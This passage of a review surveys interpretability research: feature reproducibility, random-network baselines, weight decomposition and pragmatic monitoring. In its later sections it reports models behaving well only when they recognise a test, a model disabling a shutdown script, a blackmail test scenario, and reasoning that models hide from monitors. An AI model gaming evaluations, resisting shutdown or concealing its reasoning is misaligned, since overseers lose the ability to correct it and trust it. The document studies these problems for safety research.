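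This shows that the directions of large dictionaries have a common structure, but it is weaker evidence that the model builds "Einstein" from these entries. The sums accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. A model with a separate feature for Einstein might also place that feature near its features for scientists and Germany because it uses them in similar contexts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

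### The same training with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with the same dictionary size, about 32,000 latents, on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that paired each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B. When they compared dictionaries trained from nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents had no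 match in any of the other eight.

Unmatched latents had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in the other dictionary was unrelated. A researcher who trained only one dictionary could therefore miss a clear feature, or treat a latent that appeared only because of the random seed as a discovery.

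The amount of agreement depends on the method. Older autoencoders, which penalise the sum of the latents' values, agreed more than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of small dictionaries of this older type had reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training also increased agreement. Larger dictionaries reduced it, which casts some doubt on the hope that a big enough dictionary will contain the model's true features.

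Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make the disagreement look less serious. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run and found that the stable ones are mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They also tend to lie in subspaces that reappear across runs.

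Two runs can find the same subspace without finding any of the same directions. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so Paulo and Belrose would count all six latents as unmatched. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. In such cases the subspace may be a real part of the model, while the choice of directions within it is arbitrary.

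*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary's good performance does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often defend the parts they find by showing that people or language models can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this is good evidence that a network learned those parts. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies they also randomised the vectors that represent the tokens. As a control, they ran the trained models with each token's vector replaced by new random noise each time the token appeared.

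A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary and used the descriptions to judge whether tokens in a text had been correctly marked as activating a latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control did little better than guessing. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version.

But in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they mostly still responded to one token or a few. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so a latent for a single word is easy to find and describe. Such a latent reflects the text more than anything the network has learned.

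Heap and colleagues therefore recommend random networks as a routine comparison. The same check would be useful for description scores of neurons and weight pieces. Their result does not undermine experiments in which changing a latent changes a trained model's answer in a specific, predicted way, such as replacing Texas with California to get "Sacramento", because a random network has no such answers to change.

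The problem goes beyond autoencoders. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare it to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which parts of a dead salmon's brain seemed, under standard statistics, to respond to photographs of people. They note that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

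### Counting the explanations of one small network

One can list the alternative decompositions of a small enough network. Méloux and colleagues counted every logic-gate reading of the 85 working sub-networks in their small XOR network and found 45,543 explanations. They also started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, then looked for neurons whose values behaved like those gates when swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

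Slightly larger networks had far more explanations. When the team increased each of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These counts exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement.

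Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so some of them are probably due to spare capacity. Language models use their neurons for many more tasks, but they are also far larger, and nobody can count their explanations this way. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

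A sub-network counted as a circuit if it gave the right answers with everything else removed. The six-piece circuit for "The princess lost her crown" passed the same test. Many of the 85 circuits might fail a stricter test that required the rest of the network to be removable in any combination. Méloux and colleagues suggest something similar, that an explanation should account for all of a network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

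### Giving VPD more room

VPD, the method that splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, does apply the stricter test, and the number of pieces it uses is much more stable than the number of latents in a dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on their small transformer with room for half, one, two and four times as many pieces as in their main decomposition, or from about 19,500 to 156,000. They counted a piece as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, with about the same accuracy and the same number active at a time. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition comes from a different threshold.)

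For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and nearly all the latents came into use at both sizes. They compared the latents' directions and concluded that the larger transcoders were mostly splitting features the smaller ones had already found. Growth in the number of latents used would not be enough to show this, because it could also come from new features.

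VPD discourages splitting because the pieces it marks as unneeded must be safe to put back. In the two-by-two identity matrix, for example, the input (3, 4) needs both copying pieces. Adding a specialised piece that reads and writes along (0.6, 0.8) could reduce the number needed to one, because on (3, 4) this piece reads 5 and writes (3, 4), which is the right output.

| Pieces left on for the input (3, 4) | Output |
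|---|---|
| Specialised piece only | (3, 4) |
| Specialised piece and first copying piece | (6, 4) |
| Specialised piece and both copying pieces | (6, 8) |

VPD's random and adversarial masks would restore the copying pieces and expose the error. The remainder could cancel the extra piece, but the remainder must also be removable. Transcoders have no such test. A latent below its threshold stays off, so a specialised latent can replace two general ones without conflict.

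This is good evidence that VPD doesn't just fill the available space, as the transcoders appear to. But even the smallest run had room for nearly three times as many pieces as it used, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when space is short. Changing other choices a researcher makes, such as the penalty on needed pieces, could also give a different stable number.

Different runs can also produce a similar number of pieces but not the same pieces. Pieces from runs with different random seeds seem to match only moderately, with a mean maximum cosine similarity of roughly 0.5. This measure takes each piece's similarity to its closest match in the other run and averages over pieces. An average of 0.5 could mean that about half the pieces recur almost exactly and the rest hardly at all, or that most recur loosely. We should expect some mismatch, because nothing in VPD favors one set of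 directions over another for pieces that are always active together. Checking whether the mismatched pieces span the same subspaces, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for latents, would show how much of the disagreement has this harmless cause.

### Real parts, useful parts and undefined parts

Some researchers think networks have real parts that a good method can discover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. On this view, one can ask how well an explanation fits a model regardless of how the explanation will be used. Cammarata is also a realist, since he considers a network's own mechanisms to be its building blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that the pieces their method finds come close to a network's true mechanisms, but they acknowledge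 in a footnote that this depends on the philosophical assumption that networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

Realism fits the fact that some parts recur, such as the single neurons that many transcoder latents match. The seed comparisons are harder for a realist to explain. A realist could answer that an unreliable method's results are weak evidence about whether its target exists, or that researchers have been looking for single directions when the real parts are subspaces.

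Others think several decompositions can be valid for different purposes. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the space of activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. They suggest that researchers can divide each category further, and that no level of division is the right one. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists can use either without deciding which is real.

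A decomposition can still be wrong on this view. Decomposing the counting network into the parts of XOR's difference network would give a false account of it for any purpose that depends on its inner workings. The comparison with physics also makes interpretability look stronger than the evidence supports. Physicists can translate exactly between their two formulations, but nobody has shown that two dictionaries from different seeds, or 45,543 readings of one XOR network, can be translated into one another in the same way.

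Researchers can also set the question aside without taking a position on it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving concrete problems directly. That is a judgement about where effort is most useful, and one right decomposition could still exist but be too difficult to find.

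A third view is that the question is premature because the field's basic terms are unclear. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training and the useful ones survive. The predictions of this "circuit Darwinism" depend on exactly how a circuit and its environment are defined, and the obvious definitions do not seem consistent. The essay concludes that these apparent implementation details were the real source of confusion, and that researchers need a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of. It sketches a way to work backwards, by looking for things that training selects together and defining circuits from those.

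### Results that would favour each view

The best evidence that a network has real parts would be that methods with different biases find the same ones. Researchers could decompose one model into neurons, latents and weight pieces, using several seeds for the methods that need training, and test whether the components match. Matching components should respond to the same inputs and have the same effect when changed. The match would also have to be much closer than in a network with random weights, because methods can find matching components that reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

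The view that several decompositions are valid would gain support if two of them passed the strictest tests on the same model and predicted its behaviour equally well on new inputs, but divided it into different parts. The support would be stronger if each were better for a different task, such as editing facts or predicting errors. If researchers found an exact translation between the two, realists could reply that both describe the same underlying parts.

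If the trouble lies in the definitions, small changes to them should change the answer. To test this, several teams could look for the circuit behind the same behaviour in one network, each using a slightly different but reasonable definition of "circuit". If their circuits had little in common, arguing over which was the real one would be pointless until the field agreed on a definition. Networks with mechanisms built in by their designers could then help the field choose one, because a good definition should at least pick out those mechanisms.

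## What people have done with the parts

People who disagree about whether a network has real parts can still ask whether the proposed parts are useful. Knowing them could help someone predict what a model will do, change its behaviour or check it for faults. But there are already easier ways to do all three, such as reading the model's written reasoning, training it a little further, or training a small classifier on its activations, so finding the parts is worth the effort only if it gives better results.

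### Rewriting one piece by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether they understood one of their weight pieces well enough to edit it. They chose one of the pieces that matter at the start of an emoticon. They kept its read direction V, so that it would act on the same text, and replaced its write direction U, so that the model completed emoticons with "o".

The edit adds another rank-one matrix, (U′ − U)Vᵀ, to the weight matrix, where U′ is the new write direction. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, also adds a low-rank matrix to the original weights, but an optimiser finds that matrix by training on examples of the desired behaviour, whereas a person chooses the edit.

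Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA trained on 10 examples and on 947. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on both measures. They also call their example cherry-picked. The edit is good evidence that they had understood this piece, because they predicted what a new write direction would do. But it is no reason to prefer hand edits to fine-tuning when a few hundred examples are available, especially since the decomposition first had to be trained on billions of tokens. One decomposition could serve for many edits, though.

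One proposal is to combine the two methods by letting LoRA train only the read or write directions of chosen pieces. Another is to describe each step of ordinary training as strengthening, weakening or altering existing pieces, which might show what fine-tuning has taught a model.

### Decomposing only what some inputs need

Someone who wants to edit how a network handles emoticons doesn't need the thousands of other pieces. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced a version of the method that looks only for the pieces the network needs to process a chosen set of inputs, called the target data.

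Running the decomposition on only the target data does not work, because different pieces can give the same output on that data. Suppose the matrix is the two-by-two identity and the only target input is (1, 0). A piece that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 0) gives the right output. So does a piece that reads along (1, 5) and writes along (1, 0), because the input's dot product with either reading direction is 1. But removing the first piece from the matrix can affect other inputs differently from removing the second.

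| Input | Whole matrix | Without the piece that reads (1, 0) | Without the piece that reads (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−5, 1) |

Removing the second piece ruins the output on an input unrelated to the target, so Vigouroux and Sharkey also train on ordinary text. Each matrix has a catch-all component, equal to the original weights minus all the pieces. The catch-all is always fully on for ordinary text, but on target data an adversary can turn it down by any amount, so the pieces have to reproduce the output without relying on it.

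Training penalizes every piece that either kind of text needs, but it doesn't penalize the catch-all. Any mechanism that only ordinary text uses therefore ends up in the catch-all, where it doesn't have to be decomposed. The penalty also rules out the piece that reads (1, 5). On the input (0, 1), either that piece would have to be marked as needed, which adds to the penalty, or the output would be wrong when the piece is turned down.

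In the toy network with 100 functions, targeting three of the inputs gave exactly three pieces for the first matrix. The method needed space for as few as five pieces, compared with at least 100 for the full decomposition, and converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

### Whether two runs agree

Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", in the four-layer transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. These lines load two popular Python libraries, and programmers almost always complete them with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random seeds produced very similar pieces, especially in their read directions. The write directions in the query and key matrices agreed less well, since queries and keys can change together and still match.

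They also checked whether a joint run on both prompts found the same pieces as the two single-prompt runs combined. The joint run found 77 pieces, and 69 of them strongly matched pieces from the single-prompt runs. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run, and 32 both.

Targeted decompositions from different seeds agree much more closely than full decompositions of the same model, whose similarity is about 0.5, but the targeted task is also easier. On these two prompts, the full decomposition uses 1,708 pieces and the targeted one has 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that pieces can merge into one if they always act together in fixed proportions on the target data. Two runs could agree on a merged piece even if they would divide it differently, so the result doesn't show that the smaller pieces are reproducible.

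### A model that only writes CSS

A broader test targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It used about 7% of the compute of the published full decomposition and was at least as accurate. It found 1,638 pieces, compared with 9,972 for the whole model.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then ran a model made of only these pieces. Its predictions diverged from the original's by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tried. A divergence of 0.6 means that the small model gives the tokens the original expects about 55% of their original probability, on a geometric average. A divergence of 2 means it gives them about 14%. The small model therefore keeps much of the original's ability to write CSS but is far from an exact copy. It tends to repeat "the" on English and "count" on Python.

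Removing CSS from the full model is harder, because many of the 1,638 pieces also matter for other text. The researchers made a shortlist of pieces that are often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. Some have narrow roles, such as being active on numbers that come before a unit of measurement. One is active on the spaces that indent CSS code but not on those that indent Python. Removing any one of three shortlisted pieces made the model worse at CSS without affecting other languages, but fell far short of removing the whole skill.

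### Making numpy "pd" and pandas "np"

Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted the same two import lines in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They found 248 pieces, some affecting only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and some both. Removing the pieces specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and left predictions on other text almost identical, with a divergence below 0.01. When they trained on the two prompts without ordinary text or a catch-all, every piece they found had large side effects on other text.

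They then tried to swap the two completions. They picked two pairs of pieces in the ninth block, one pair in the attention value matrix and one in the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the stream. Each pair had one piece specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. They swapped the write directions within each pair and kept the read directions.

The pieces respond with different strengths, so the new directions needed rescaling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the numpy piece responds with a strength of 4 on its prompt and the pandas piece with a strength of 2 on its own. After the swap, the numpy piece should write the pandas direction scaled by 0.5, so that it adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 units, as much as the pandas piece used to add.

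The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of real code. Most other predictions hardly changed, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose the pairs before testing them and tried no others, so they did not select this result from many attempts. Training had rewarded pieces for being safe to remove but not for working after rewiring, so this result is stronger evidence than the removals that the pieces match the model's mechanism.

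The researchers note several limits. A narrow target reveals only part of a mechanism. In a toy network with a rank-two mechanism, targeting one input found only part of it, while targeting three inputs found all of it. The import lines are short memorised sequences, which are much easier to edit than knowledge about the world, and the 12-layer model is very small by current standards.

Redundancy could cause a worse failure. Like ACDC, the automated circuit search, the method can keep one of two copies of a fact and miss the other, which ends up in the catch-all. Someone who removed the first copy would wrongly believe the fact was gone. To look for such cases, Vigouroux and Sharkey compared removing a piece from the full model with removing it from the circuit alone. A piece that matters only in the circuit probably has a substitute outside it. The method missed many pieces in a toy network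 built so that either of two attention layers could do the job. It seemed to find everything for the import lines, but early signs suggested it had missed some redundant mechanisms in the CSS run.

Vigouroux and Sharkey compared their edits with those from a cruder decomposition, not with fine-tuning or established methods for editing facts. The established methods usually start from a fact the researcher specifies, and several assume that particular MLP layers store it. Targeted decomposition needs only the inputs. No one has yet tested whether this leads to better edits, and the emoticon comparison is a reason to doubt it.

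### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Learned features have a longer record on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, and in December of that year, Smith and colleagues explained what the team had learned from them.

Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect something, such as a harmful request. In one test, researchers expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder latents to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it would rely on meaningful features rather than accidents of the training examples. This expectation was mostly wrong. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, or making a model lose some knowledge or skill.

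When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations. A steering vector is a single direction, usually the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. With the awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector at this, although people had worked on them for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, began a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this example.

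Autoencoders did help when researchers didn't know what to look for. Smith and colleagues credit them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, with extracting a hidden goal from a model, and with finding signs of planning. They recommend using an autoencoder to explore, but building a dataset for anything already identified. This fits the other results, since labelled examples allow a probe or steering vector to be fitted directly to the distinction that matters, while an autoencoder has to represent everything at once and may split that distinction among many latents.

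Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

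### Predicting which latent will matter

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner show that the usual descriptions of a latent can mislead people about what changing it will do. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active latents that both seemed to mean "green". Similar texts activated them, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

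The two latents had different effects because they feed into different latents. The one that mattered was connected to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages, which suggested that it should matter when the question is about a code. When the team asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this second latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

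To test the idea more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. Each group had only one latent that changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents using different information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, 1 means it always ranked it last, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Score |
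|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the latents it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than guessing, although the groups were chosen to be hard. Adding connections helped modestly. With five candidates, a score of 0.355 means an average position of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. Steering with each of the five latents would be easy and give the exact answer, so better predictions will be most useful when there are too many candidates to try.

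The team also applied the method to a test in which an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Among several latents related to desperation, only one fed into latents that seemed to represent acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one of them that made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

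### Why two large teams changed course

Smith and colleagues call the DeepMind team's new approach "pragmatic interpretability". The team still wants to use what it knows about models' internals, but it now starts from a safety problem and chooses a proxy task, one that can be measured on today's models and should track progress on that problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering, and build more complicated ones only when those fail.

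For much of 2024, Smith and colleagues measured progress on sparse autoencoders by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Nobody could say how a smaller error would affect any use of the dictionary. The team thinks it made significant tactical errors, and that it would have learned more in less time from practical tasks.

They also argue that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. If very capable AI could arrive soon, they would rather have partial tools by then. In an interview with Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda went further and said that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. In the written post, they say more ambitious work might succeed with time and investment.

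Anthropic's team made a similar turn, and the reasons Lindsey gives have more to do with urgency. According to the priorities update of 3 December 2026, most of the team's work has a horizon of at most 18 months, though the team also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

One reason to monitor a model's activations is that reading its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Activation monitors could detect what the written reasoning leaves out.

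Another reason is that AI systems have caused real incidents, including cyber attacks and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and a partial answer now is more useful to them than a complete description of the network that arrives later.

Some newer tools do not look for parts. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, describe activations in words. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used their autoencoders to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

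Results like this count as successes under the pragmatic approach. In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that such a tool can output made-up thoughts instead of the model's actual ones, and that researchers should decide whether they want to understand the machine or improve a score. Checking each important finding by other means, as Anthropic did, reduces the risk but does not guarantee that the tool's descriptions are accurate.

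### The case for continuing

Researchers who still want complete decompositions also have practical aims. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that transcoders and similar substitutes differ in form from the network, which makes it hard to edit a model precisely or predict how it will behave on a different kind of text. They plan to automate circuit tracing, because building up from single predictions to the whole model by hand would take far too long.

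Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason. If most neurons are already interpretable, researchers can study circuits without first solving the decomposition problem, and AI agents can run large numbers of experiments. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, which would answer the usual objection that the approach works only on small models. Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a more gradual approach, in which targeted decompositions give useful results early and help researchers tune a full decomposition.

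A commenter on the DeepMind post questioned how the team chooses projects, arguing that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Smith and colleagues accept that this might be true and want part of the field to keep working this way, but they think curiosity-driven research already attracts more people than its results justify. They also report that Lindsey's team, which they admire, explores freely at first and uses measurable tasks mainly to confirm a finding at the end.

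Researchers disagree more sharply over small models. Smith and colleagues do not consider toy networks or models like GPT-2 Small generally useful to explore, because discoveries in them may not carry over to leading models. Nearly all the work on weight pieces has used models the size of GPT-2 Small or smaller. Its proponents want to get the method right on small models first, because a method that cannot explain a small model is unlikely to explain a large one.

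The two sides would also judge success differently. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the pragmatic goal as monitoring and control tools with an immediate, measurable effect on problems such as hidden goals. By that standard, the steering vector for test awareness succeeded, although nobody could explain how the model used it. The survey's entry on full reverse engineering, *Reverse engineering*, sets a higher standard, under which researchers should be able to predict what a model will do in new situations, safely change its goals, and audit it with high confidence.

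A pragmatist can accept a complete decomposition as a tool if it does better on a task. Smith and colleagues say they would welcome any complicated method that demonstrably works, and they count some tests of understanding as good tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have trained into a model. But a probe or steering vector detects only what someone thought to look for. People who want a complete decomposition hope it would also reveal mechanisms nobody suspected and let them say with some confidence that a dangerous one was absent. No current decomposition supports the claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Bushnaq and colleagues have examined only a small number of behaviours, even in their 67-million-parameter model.
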